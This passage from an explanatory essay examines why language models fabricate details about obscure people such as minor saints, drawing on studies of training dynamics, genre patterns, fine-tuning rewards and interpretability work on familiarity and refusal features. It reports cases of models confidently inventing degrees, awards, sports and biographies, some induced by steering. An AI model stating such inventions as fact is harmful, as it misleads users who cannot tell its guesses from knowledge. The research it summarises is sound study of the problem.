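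During that stage, the models were building the connections between layers that let them use a name to look up a fact. The researchers tested this by training new models with attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another, taken from older models. A new model skipped the middle stage if its patterns came from a model that had finished it.

Making some people appear more often than others shortened the middle stage, which may partly explain why celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. It also slowed learning about the people who appeared least. Real text mentions some people far more often than others, so a model trained on it should soon learn how to recall facts about people in general, but take a long time to learn about each obscure one.

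When the models started to learn about the people in their training data, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who weren't in it. They were less confident about these people than about those in the data, but more confident than the overall frequencies justified. Before this stage, they had no better basis for predictions about people outside the data, but their probabilities reflected that lack of information.

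The singleton rate can't explain these errors. The people in the training data appeared repeatedly, so there were few or no singletons, and the bounds would put the minimum error rate at about zero. The bounds assume that questions come from the same source as the training text, but Zucchet and colleagues asked about people whom that source never included. Similarly, a model may confidently answer a question about a saint missing from its entire training text, even if its singleton rate for saints is low.

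Adding the missing people later was difficult. A model fine-tuned on new individuals lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies limited how much was lost in the end but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the models still had the means to look up a fact by name. Learning about new people seems to have overwritten old facts in the layers that store them.

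## Does a familiar pattern encourage invention?

One possible reason a language model invents details about an obscure hermit is that its training data contains a great deal about other hermits. Having almost no text about him explains why the model lacks the facts, but not why it makes some up instead of responding that it doesn't have them.

When a model predicts a detail about someone, it can draw on what it has learned about that person and on what is usual for people of that type. If it has learned little about the person, the type does most of the work. The probability of a detail given the name and the type then approaches its probability given the type alone:

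*P*(detail | name, type) ≈ *P*(detail | type)

The most likely details for an obscure abbot are noble parents, a pious childhood and some healings, which are stock elements of saints' lives. Readers find these details convincing because they have seen them in the lives of other saints.

The pattern hypothesis also covers how often a model invents details, as well as what it invents. It predicts that if a model has equally little information about two people, it will invent more and abstain less for the one written about in the genre with the stronger pattern.

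A familiar pattern could encourage invention if a model abstains only when it is unsure of its answer. Suppose that 80% of the abbots in its training text have noble parents. The model can then be fairly confident that an abbot who isn't in that text had noble parents too, but the pattern gives it no such confidence about his feast day. On this reasoning, a pattern should mainly encourage a model to invent the details that the pattern predicts.

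### A worked example

In an example with made-up numbers, someone asks a model 100 questions about an abbot whose Life follows the usual plan, and 100 about an equally obscure tenant who appears only in a manor's court records. The model can recall 20 answers about each. When it can't recall an answer, it declines to answer 25% of the time for the abbot and 50% for the tenant. Its guesses are right 40% of the time for the abbot, whose life is predictable, and 10% for the tenant.

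| Illustrative figures | Abbot | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recalled | 20 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 40 |
| Guesses that are right | 24 | 4 |
| Guesses that are wrong | 36 | 36 |
| All correct answers | 44 | 24 |
| All fabrications (right and wrong guesses) | 60 | 40 |

The model fabricates 50% more answers about the abbot than about the other man, yet its error rate is 36% for both. A researcher who counted false answers would therefore find no effect of genre, while counting correct answers would make it seem that the model knows almost twice as much about the abbot.

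If *k* is the chance of recalling an answer, *a* the chance of abstaining when recall fails, and *g* the chance that a guess is right, the error rate is (1 − *k*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *g*). A strong pattern may add errors by lowering *a*, but it also removes some by raising *g*. With the abstention rates above, the abbot gets more false answers than the tenant only if fewer than 40% of the guesses about him are right. If every question asked for an exact date, almost all guesses would be wrong, and the model would give roughly 60 false answers about the abbot and 40 about the tenant.

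### Typical lives

Ethan Zuckerman, who has taught at Harvard and MIT, describes in Prospect how he repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT for his biography. It usually gave him a master's degree from Harvard and sometimes a PhD from MIT, though he has only a bachelor's degree. When friends tried the same thing at his request, ChatGPT invented MacArthur grants for some of them and Nobel prizes for several computer scientists, though there is no Nobel prize in computer science. It also gave almost everyone a spouse and two children, including people who were single.

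Zuckerman calls these changes "upgrades" and attributes them to the biographies people put online, which are mostly about impressive people. People who mention their families in these biographies tend to be happy with them. Some of his friends' biographies ended in an early death, which he thinks is because many online biographies are obituaries.

The model evidently had some information about Zuckerman, since it named universities where he had taught. It then added the degrees that people who teach there usually have. But these are anecdotes about an early model, and Zuckerman did not count how often it got such details right, so they illustrate what a model invents but can't show that the genre made it invent more.

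In *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Monperrus (2026) ran a more systematic version of this test. He requested "biography of Martin Monperrus" from a range of models and checked every answer himself. Many of the false details were of a kind typical in an academic's biography. Three models gave him a European Research Council award he had not won, and five invented a research group for him, with an acronym. Several dated his PhD to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008.

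However, 13 of the 33 models in his ranking, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, made no errors, so a strong pattern doesn't force a model to invent. Length may explain some of the difference. The shortest biography had no errors, while the longest, about eight times as long, had at least ten. The test covers one person and one answer from each model, so the ranking could easily change with another name.

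### Common associations and rare facts

A pattern can also displace a fact in the model's training data. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because the country's association with him outweighs the word "singer".

To measure this effect, they trained models on artificial statements made of random tokens. The statements came in two groups that shared most of their wording but had different answers, and one group was more common than the other. They varied two ratios:

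- *P* is the number of examples of the common statement divided by the number of examples of the rare one.
- *L* is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone.

Models gave the common answer to the rare question more often as each ratio grew, and the rate rose linearly with the ratio's logarithm. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore raised the rate as much as going from 10:1 to 100:1. In the limit, the model's prediction depended only on the shared words.

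Formulaic Lives should have a high *L*, because little besides the name distinguishes one from another. If a sentence about an abbot has 30 tokens and three of them are his name, *L* is 10. This is the most specific reason to expect errors about saints, but it is an extrapolation from random tokens. The rare answers in the experiment were also in the training text, so the result applies to facts that a pattern overrides and not to facts absent from that text.

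Larger models made more of these errors, although Ye, Kim and colleagues found that larger models do better on entities mentioned only once. The two findings are compatible because a model can store more rare facts and still override some of them when a question closely resembles a common one.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, directly varied the strength of an association. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one. They then further trained three existing models on data in which one of the shared facts appeared more often with one person than with the other. The greater the imbalance, the more the models favoured the person who appeared more often with that fact. On the researchers' scale, the preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 for Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 for Llama-3.2.

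This is causal evidence that repetition strengthens an association enough to affect later answers. But strong associations alone do not produce errors. Removing a key phrase from questions about real scientists changed the model's preference between the two candidates by about as much when it had answered correctly as when it had answered wrongly. Associations help a model when they point to the right person, and the model erred when associations with the wrong person outweighed the evidence for the right one.

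Familiar patterns can even override information in the question. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, as people usually do for short distances, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Missing knowledge can't easily explain these errors, because the questions contained the relevant constraints. However, the models had to choose between two options, so the test didn't measure whether they would abstain.

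### Does a stronger pattern reduce abstention?

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, come closest to testing this. They invented 20,000 people with details such as a birth city, university and employer, and linked surnames to particular details, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The surname determined a detail with probability *ρ*, the strength of the link, and otherwise they drew the detail at random.

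They trained small models on 10,000 of these people, using 50 differently worded texts for each. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers, including questions about people outside the training data, which had the answer "I don't know". Whatever the value of *ρ*, every known person appeared about equally often and the unknown people never appeared, so the experiment varied the pattern while holding rarity fixed.

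As *ρ* rose, the models answered "I don't know" less often about people absent from their training data and more often gave the answer that the surname suggested. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

This supports the hypothesis, but the pattern may also have increased invention by weakening the models' knowledge. The models became less accurate about the people they had been trained on. When a surname predicts the answer, a model has less need to learn which details belong to which full name, so it may become worse at telling known people from unknown ones.

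The models' guesses were also sensible. When *ρ* is 0.9, guessing from the surname gives the right answer for at least 90% of people generated in the same way. The models had no source for their answers, so they were still fabricating, but most of the answers would have been true in a real population of this kind.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used a pattern in wording, which is closer to a genre. They linked the phrasing of a question to the kind of detail it asked for, such as a profession. The models again abstained less often about unknown people as the link became stronger. But in the "I don't know" examples, only questions about unknown people followed this link, while the phrasing of questions about known people varied freely. The models may have learned to abstain in response to a particular phrasing, and so abstained less when it was absent.

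Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in commercial models. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 were more confident and more consistent when the things named in the question and in their answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The researchers attribute this to the association's link with computer scientists in general, which is about eight times as strong as the academy's. But by their measure, Adve's name is also linked more closely to the association than to the academy, so the error could come from training text about her, not only from what is typical of her profession.

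### What fine-tuning teaches a model to fall back on

Neural networks often fall back on a typical answer. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often approach the best constant guess, the one it would make without information about the input.

Fine-tuning can change what a language model guesses when a question is unfamiliar. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to the questions unfamiliar to the model were always B or C. On new questions, its answers shifted further towards B and C the less familiar the question was. In another version, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D, and the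 model's answers shifted towards an even spread.

The next experiment was similar but used trivia questions. When the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples had the answer "I don't know", the model learned to give that answer to unfamiliar questions. When the same number of "I don't know" answers went to randomly chosen examples, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So for the model to learn when to abstain, the "I don't know" answers had to be paired with questions it couldn't answer.

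By the same logic, fine-tuning a model on full biographies of people it has little information about would teach it to write full biographies of such people. The researchers saw this when they trained a model on biographies and plot summaries. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, Jim Henson's early television puppet show, the model gave a plausible but false premise for a children's programme, in which a small yellow dog lives with a boy called Jimmy.

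Such errors became less common after training with a second model that scored each answer, giving low scores to claims it could not verify. The share of true facts in biographies rose from 47% to 64%. The new version gave less detail about *Sam and Friends* and described the puppets correctly, though it wrongly called the show a series of short films.

The reward that a model receives can also make a pattern matter more. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also cost 3 points, the model learned to guess at unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, it learned to abstain. If a guess is right with probability *g*, its expected reward is

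2*g* − 3(1 − *g*) = 5*g* − 3

Guessing is therefore better than abstaining, which scores 0, only when *g* is above 60%. A random choice among four options has an expected reward of −1.75, so abstaining is better. But if 80% of abbots are nobly born, guessing "noble" has an expected reward of 1. Training with this reward would teach a model to state that an unknown abbot was nobly born and to avoid guessing his feast day, for which the expected reward is about −2.99.

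The researchers did not test predictable details of this kind. They also note that their account covers questions entirely unfamiliar to the model, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. Questions about most minor saints probably belong to this less understood group, since a model may know the saint's name and region but little else.

### Names that fit a pattern

Researchers can also ask about things that don't exist, so that any information a model gives about them must be wrong. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones. For events, works and places, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase, producing names such as "Battle for Wagner". For medical, scientific and legal terms, they swapped or blended words. They discarded any name that appeared in the Dolma corpus.

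The researchers asked each model whether the thing existed, what it was, when it dated from and where it came from. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model answered as if the thing were real. The averages for dates and places are based on the results for the six models they tested on the full set.

| Question | Average of six models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
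| Does it exist? | 16.2% | 10.0% | 46.5% |
| When? | 22.0% | 1.4% | 76.7% |
| Where? | 28.7% | 4.0% | 83.5% |
| What is it? | 33.4% | 13.8% | 86.7% |

On average, models made more errors when the question was worded as if the thing existed. The gap was much wider for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. With little reasoning, it affirmed the existence of 5% of the invented events, works and places, but gave a location for 80% of them. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, affirming invented names more often than it made up dates and places. Someone who asks where a saint was abbot also assumes that he existed and was an abbot.

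Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when a question has many plausible answers. A date has to be specific, whereas many descriptions of a battle would sound reasonable.

Every name in the test follows a pattern, so there is no unpatterned group, but the results by category allow a rough comparison. On average, six models invented a meaning for 47% of names modelled on diseases, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", but for only 22% of names such as "Airsicol", modelled on a list that includes drugs. All six invented meanings more often for the disease names. For dates, the average rates of invention were closer, at 21% and 18%. The words in "hemophilia lymphoma" suggest what the disease might be, but not when it was identified. These results fit the idea that a pattern mainly encourages models to invent the details it predicts, although the two groups of names also differ in other ways.

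Models treated invented names much as they treated rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare real names (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and 0.322 with abstention on common names (at least 500 matches). This helps justify using invented names to study rare ones, but it doesn't show that the naming pattern caused the wrong answers, because a model that is cautious in general will abstain on both.

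The results may not carry over to people either. Jung and Gonen built their set from terms, events, works and places, and for privacy they removed likely names of people from those they took from PopQA. Human raters also found the invented events, works and places less specific than rare real ones, with average scores of 2.64 and 3.62 out of 5. Some of the names, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", are plainly odd, which might make it easier for a model to abstain.

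Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, did vary how well a name fits its pattern. They invented 200 names for bacteria in four sets of 50:

| How they made the name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
| A real genus and an invented species | Escherichia phantasmus |
| An invented genus and a real species | Pseudobacterium coli |

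They then asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each one as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also allowed the models to say they had none. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in no more than 0.5% of answers, and the worst did so in about 65%.

If patterns encourage invention, models should claim more knowledge of "Escherichia phantasmus" than of "Blue Apple". The published ranges combine all four sets, so they don't show whether models do. Claiming extensive knowledge of a bacterium is also different from inventing facts about how it lives. But the design would be easy to adapt to saints, with names that range from obviously wrong to convincingly Cornish.

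### Lucky guesses and familiar names

Patterns also help models give correct answers. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) argues that when a fact is missing from the training data, a good model should make an educated guess, for example using Enrico Fermi's Italian name to guess that he was born in Rome. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists facts that a model could predict even though they were absent from its training data, including that the economist Jean-Baptiste Say spoke French and that the Sufi mystic Bayazid Bastami was a Muslim.

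Names can also mislead a model. According to *LM-CORE* (2022), the early model BERT can predict that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy even when this is false. All the baseline models were substantially less accurate on a version of the test without names that hint at the answer, so part of their apparent knowledge came from guessing from names.

Whether this counts against the pattern hypothesis depends on what we want to measure. A model that guesses Rome for everyone with an Italian name will be right more often than one that abstains, and someone who wants a best guess may prefer it. But it gives the same kind of answer whether or not it has any information about the person, so readers can't tell which answers are guesses. The problem is worse for saints, because it may be impossible to check the guess.

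One remedy is to give credit only for details that a model couldn't have guessed. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) does this for living people. Its earlier scoring method gave credit for how much an answer covered, and models seemed to know more about people with Chinese names when asked in Chinese because the Chinese answers were longer. When the paper counted only specific facts that a model couldn't guess, the language of the question made little difference. A test on saints could likewise give credit for naming a saint's burial place or feast day, but not for saying that the saint healed the sick.

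The effect of a familiar pattern is hard to separate from the effect of a familiar name. "Escherichia phantasmus" fits the naming rules for bacteria better than "Blue Apple", but it also contains the name of a well-known genus. Similarly, an invented Saint Petroc of a nonexistent parish would fit the genre and share a name with a real saint. If a model wrote him a biography, it might be filling in the pattern or confusing him with the real saint. When comparing names that fit a pattern with names that don't, it would help to use rare names in both groups, as long as they were equally unfamiliar to the model.

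No published study appears to have compared rare and common people across formulaic and less formulaic genres. Such a study would need obscure saints and equally obscure people from a source like court records, along with famous people of both kinds. Researchers would ask models about both predictable and arbitrary details and let them abstain. If models abstained less often for the obscure saints than for the other obscure people, but only when asked about noble birth or healings, the pattern would mainly be helping them guess correctly. If they also abstained less often when asked about feast days, which the pattern doesn't help predict, the genre itself would be encouraging them to invent.

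## Does the model register that it does not know someone?

A model can decline to answer questions about an obscure abbot only if its hidden states differ between him and people who appear often in its training data. A pattern in the hidden states that separates entities the model recognises from those it doesn't is called a familiarity signal. Researchers have found familiarity signals in several families of models. In some families, they can make the model answer or decline by changing the signal. Models in other families have the signal but nearly always answer.

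### Sparse autoencoders

Much of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break a hidden state into simpler parts. An autoencoder approximates the hidden state *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, a vector with as many numbers as the hidden state, and *b* is a constant vector. Each *a* is a strength that changes from token to token and is usually zero. A feature is a direction together with its strength, and it is active when its strength is above zero.

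Training a sparse autoencoder typically means minimising the squared difference between the hidden state and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows with the number of active features. The penalty keeps that number small, which is what "sparse" means here. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used an autoencoder that describes each hidden state of 2,048 numbers with 50 active features out of 32,768.

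Researchers work out what each of the autoencoder's features responds to by reading the passages that activate it, so a feature's name is an interpretation. With a probe, they choose what to look for in advance.

Researchers can also experiment on features by steering, which means adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the hidden state, so that *x* becomes *x* + *αd*. This is equivalent to raising that feature's strength. If the model's answer changes, the direction affects the answer, which a probe can't show by itself.

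### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model has facts about an entity. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, complete statements about details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. The researchers labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two details right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong.

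The researchers discarded any entity for which the model got exactly one detail right. This separated the two groups more clearly, but it would probably exclude many minor saints, since a model may know a saint's region and little else. The researchers acknowledge that some labels are wrong, because a model can guess a detail correctly, or know an entity but miss the details they chose.

For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on the last token of a name, by which point the model has processed the whole name. Let *f*(known) be the share of known entities on which the feature is active, and *f*(unknown) the share of unknown ones. The separation scores are:

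*s*(known) = *f*(known) − *f*(unknown)

*s*(unknown) = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known)

For example, a feature active on 70% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would have an unknown score of 0.6. A perfect detector would score 1.

A feature might respond only to unknown basketball players. To find a more general one, the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens, since those respond to much besides names.

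The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. That model's top known-entity feature is active on LeBron James and San Francisco. Its top unknown-entity feature is active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A name can therefore fit a familiar pattern, and differ from a famous title by one word, without the model treating it as known.

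The researchers also tested the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model and 55% in the larger one, while the known-entity feature was active on 6% and 22%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 76% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 13%. Some titles may match older songs, but a single feature evidently misses many unfamiliar names.

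The features might have been responding to unexpected letter sequences, which are more common in rare names. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text by comparing each feature's activity with the probability the model had given the token. The correlations were never above 0.07, so predictability explains very little of the signal.

### From recognition to refusal

The researchers next tested the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, while steering with the known-entity feature lowered it slightly. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction, the model refused much less often.

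Steering could also reverse individual answers. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but turning up the known-entity feature made it invent an answer. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made it decline to answer a question about a well-known player.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been taught to decline anything. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced. This would explain how a model can learn to decline questions about thousands of obscure people without seeing an example for each.

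However, the steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. The unsteered model gave Berlin as the birthplace of the basketball player Leo Barnhorst. With moderate steering, it replied that it had no access to such information, but with more it called him a soccer player, and some of the strongest settings produced garbled text. The experiments show that the direction can control refusal, but they are weaker evidence of how much it does so in normal use.

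The effects were similar but smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity feature raised refusals, but the known-entity feature didn't lower them.

### The heads that fetch facts

Ferrando and colleagues also examined how these features affect recall. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. In Gemma, early heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads extract facts from that token and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads makes the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", two teams he has played for, more likely.

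The later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even when the name was known, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it.

The researchers compared each effect with those of ten random features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention more than nine of the ten did in the smaller Gemma model and more than all ten did in Llama. In the larger Gemma model, it outperformed only one of them, and the second-best unknown-entity feature worked better.

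If the same holds for people mentioned only a few times, failing to recognise a name could prompt a refusal and also make it harder for the model to retrieve the few facts it has stored.

Asking a model directly whether it knows someone may reveal less than its hidden states do. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" followed by an entity's name, the smaller Gemma model leaned towards yes even for unknown entities, and steering changed this only slightly. A user who first asks a chatbot whether it has heard of a saint, then asks about his life, may therefore be falsely reassured.

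### The default refusal in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's internal calculations using 30 million features. For a given prompt, they could trace which features raised or lowered the activity of others to produce the response. Because the replacement is inexact, they checked its predictions by changing the corresponding features in Claude itself.

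When prompted as a base model, without a conversation format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a conversation, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the format of any conversation with the assistant activate this group, so Claude declines by default. Names also activate "unknown name" features by default, which make declining more likely. When Claude recognises a name, "known answer" and "known entity" features activate and inhibit the refusal, which lets it answer.

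| Question | Features involved | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | "Can't answer" active | Declines |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Known answer" active, "can't answer" weak or inactive | Basketball |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | "Can't answer" active, "known answer" inactive | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" weakly active and inhibiting "can't answer" | Names a paper he did not write |

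The researchers could make Claude fabricate an answer by activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. Claude then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

The two questions about papers show how the mechanism can fail without any intervention. Claude declined the question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers, because he was too little known for it to recognise. Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had a name familiar enough to weaken the refusal, but Claude could not name one of his papers and gave a famous paper from his field instead. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined this question too.

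On this account, a model is most likely to fabricate when it recognises a person's name but lacks the fact requested. It might be less likely to fabricate about an unknown hermit than about a saint whose name appears on churches across the country but whose life is hardly covered in its training data.

The evidence consists of a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their results as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how often it operates. Some experiments failed, including one in which activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Most changes had to be large to have an effect. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

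### A model that answers by default

Not every model declines by default. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and the rest covered earlier topics, either well known or obscure. The model declined 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

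Kazei searched an autoencoder for features that distinguished refusals from wrong answers. Several features correlated with refusal, including one that promoted the word "As", which usually began the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023"). No comparable feature marked fabrication. This model seems to answer by default. The mention of a recent year triggers most of its refusals, and a question about a sixth-century abbot contains no such date.

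Steering towards refusal made nearly all the wrong answers begin with refusal words, but only about 30% became refusals, because the model usually went on to answer anyway. Forcing the model to begin with those words produced about the same share of refusals. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, while correct answers stayed correct. The direction therefore affects whether the model attempts an answer, but it doesn't supply missing facts.

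The contrast with Claude is less clear than it looks, because Kazei's obscure questions often concern familiar things. A typical one is about who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Claude's mechanism might fail there too, since the award is familiar even if the winner isn't. Questions about obscure names would make a better comparison.

Models also differ in how often they decline. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly, while Qwen declined about a third and Gemma 2 2B fell in between. Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model declines or answers by default.

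### Polish models that almost never decline

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, did use obscure names. He tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented names that follow Polish word patterns. The models had to say in one sentence who or what each was.

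He read the signal at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. His idea was that a familiar name would concentrate activity in fewer neurons. If neuron *i* in a layer has activity *aᵢ*, its share of the total is

*pᵢ* = *aᵢ*² / Σ*aⱼ*²

and one measure of concentration is Σ*pᵢ*². It equals 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 1/*n* if *n* neurons contribute equally. He also calculated the entropy of the shares, which is higher when activity is more spread out. Neither measure needs labelled examples, except to choose the layer at which to read it.

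The table shows the results for athletes on whichever measure worked better. The last column counts the famous athletes for whom a strict grader accepted all five of the model's answers.

| Parameters | AUROC, famous vs invented | AUROC, famous vs obscure | AUROC, obscure vs invented | Famous athletes with all answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 of 42 |
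| 7 billion | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 of 42 |

For all four types of entity, the AUROC for separating famous from invented names was about 0.95 or higher. This is far above the roughly 0.70 that chance alone could produce with so few names and so many layers to choose from. The comparison between famous and obscure athletes is the most convincing, because all the names are real, so the signal can't come from some oddity of invented ones. Probes did even better, and a probe trained on one type of entity usually worked on the others.

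The signal was much worse at distinguishing obscure people from invented ones. For the smallest model, 0.70 is about what chance could produce. A signal like this might therefore show that a model is unfamiliar with a Cornish saint, but not whether any source mentions him.

The models rarely acted on the signal. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, of which 1,680 were about obscure or invented people. There were two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged answer.

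The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from declining, but it can't be the whole explanation. Given the same questions, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones. It did the same for seven famous athletes. A model of about this size can therefore decline when a name is unfamiliar, but Bielik's post-training apparently didn't teach it to.

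The last column of the table also shows that a model can recognise a name and still often be wrong about the entity. The smallest model's hidden states separated famous athletes from the others almost perfectly, yet the model got none of the famous ones fully right. The strict grader may have marked some answers wrong because they were cut short, but a more lenient grader still accepted all five answers for only 6 of the 42.

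### Degrees of familiarity

Comparing famous people with unknown ones can't show whether the signal distinguishes someone mentioned a few times from someone never mentioned. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) divided 1,200 real Polish people and cities into ten groups by Wikipedia page views and added 240 invented names. He trained a probe on the three most viewed groups and the invented names, then checked whether its score for the real entities rose with page views.

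| Family | Specialised training on Polish | Rank correlation between score and page views | Refusals by the largest model, out of 1,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Yes | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0 |
| PLLuM | Yes | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 | No | 0.09 | 779 |
| Qwen3 | No | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0 |

In the models with specialised Polish training, the probe's score varied with how popular a real entity was. In the others, the probe could separate real names from invented ones, but its score was only weakly related to popularity. Size alone didn't produce this relationship, since Qwen3 scored about the same with 14 billion parameters as with 1.7 billion.

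PLLuM provides stronger evidence that training text matters, because its developers trained existing models further on Polish. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model made from it, and from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo to 0.28 in the PLLuM model made from that. This suggests that a model needs enough training text about a subject area before its hidden states reflect how well known each entity is. A model trained on little hagiography might then register most minor saints in much the same way.

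Bielik's accuracy rose with the signal. The largest version answered correctly 6% of the time for the least viewed group and 68% for the most viewed.

The results are weaker evidence about the most obscure people. The probe's training examples linked its score to popularity, so some correlation was likely in any model trained on text about these entities. Within the least viewed group, which includes articles with no recorded views, the signal did not change with page views. Mozafari and colleagues found that page views are a poor guide to how often the rarest people appear in training text.

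Gemma was the only family whose largest model declined to answer, and whether it declined depended on the type of entity as well as its familiarity. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a general caution about biographies. A model with this caution might decline to describe St Austell but freely answer questions about the town named after him.

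He also steered Gemma-4-12B, using the difference between its average hidden state for famous athletes and its average for obscure and invented athletes. Moving the hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving them towards "familiar" reduced refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for all of them. Steering in random directions at the same strength never produced a refusal and often made the output nonsensical.

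This agrees with the results from Gemma 2, and the controls make it unlikely that the effect came from disrupting the model in general. But Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes he used to estimate it, and he applied it throughout the answer. So the experiment doesn't establish that the signal the model forms while reading a question normally determines whether it declines to answer.

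### Safe general answers

Someone who doesn't know where an abbot was born can write something less specific, such as "somewhere in Wales" or "a Breton abbot", instead of inventing a birthplace or declining to answer. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, named this move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are as informative as the conversation requires but assert only what they know. When these two aims conflict, a speaker can retreat to a more general claim.

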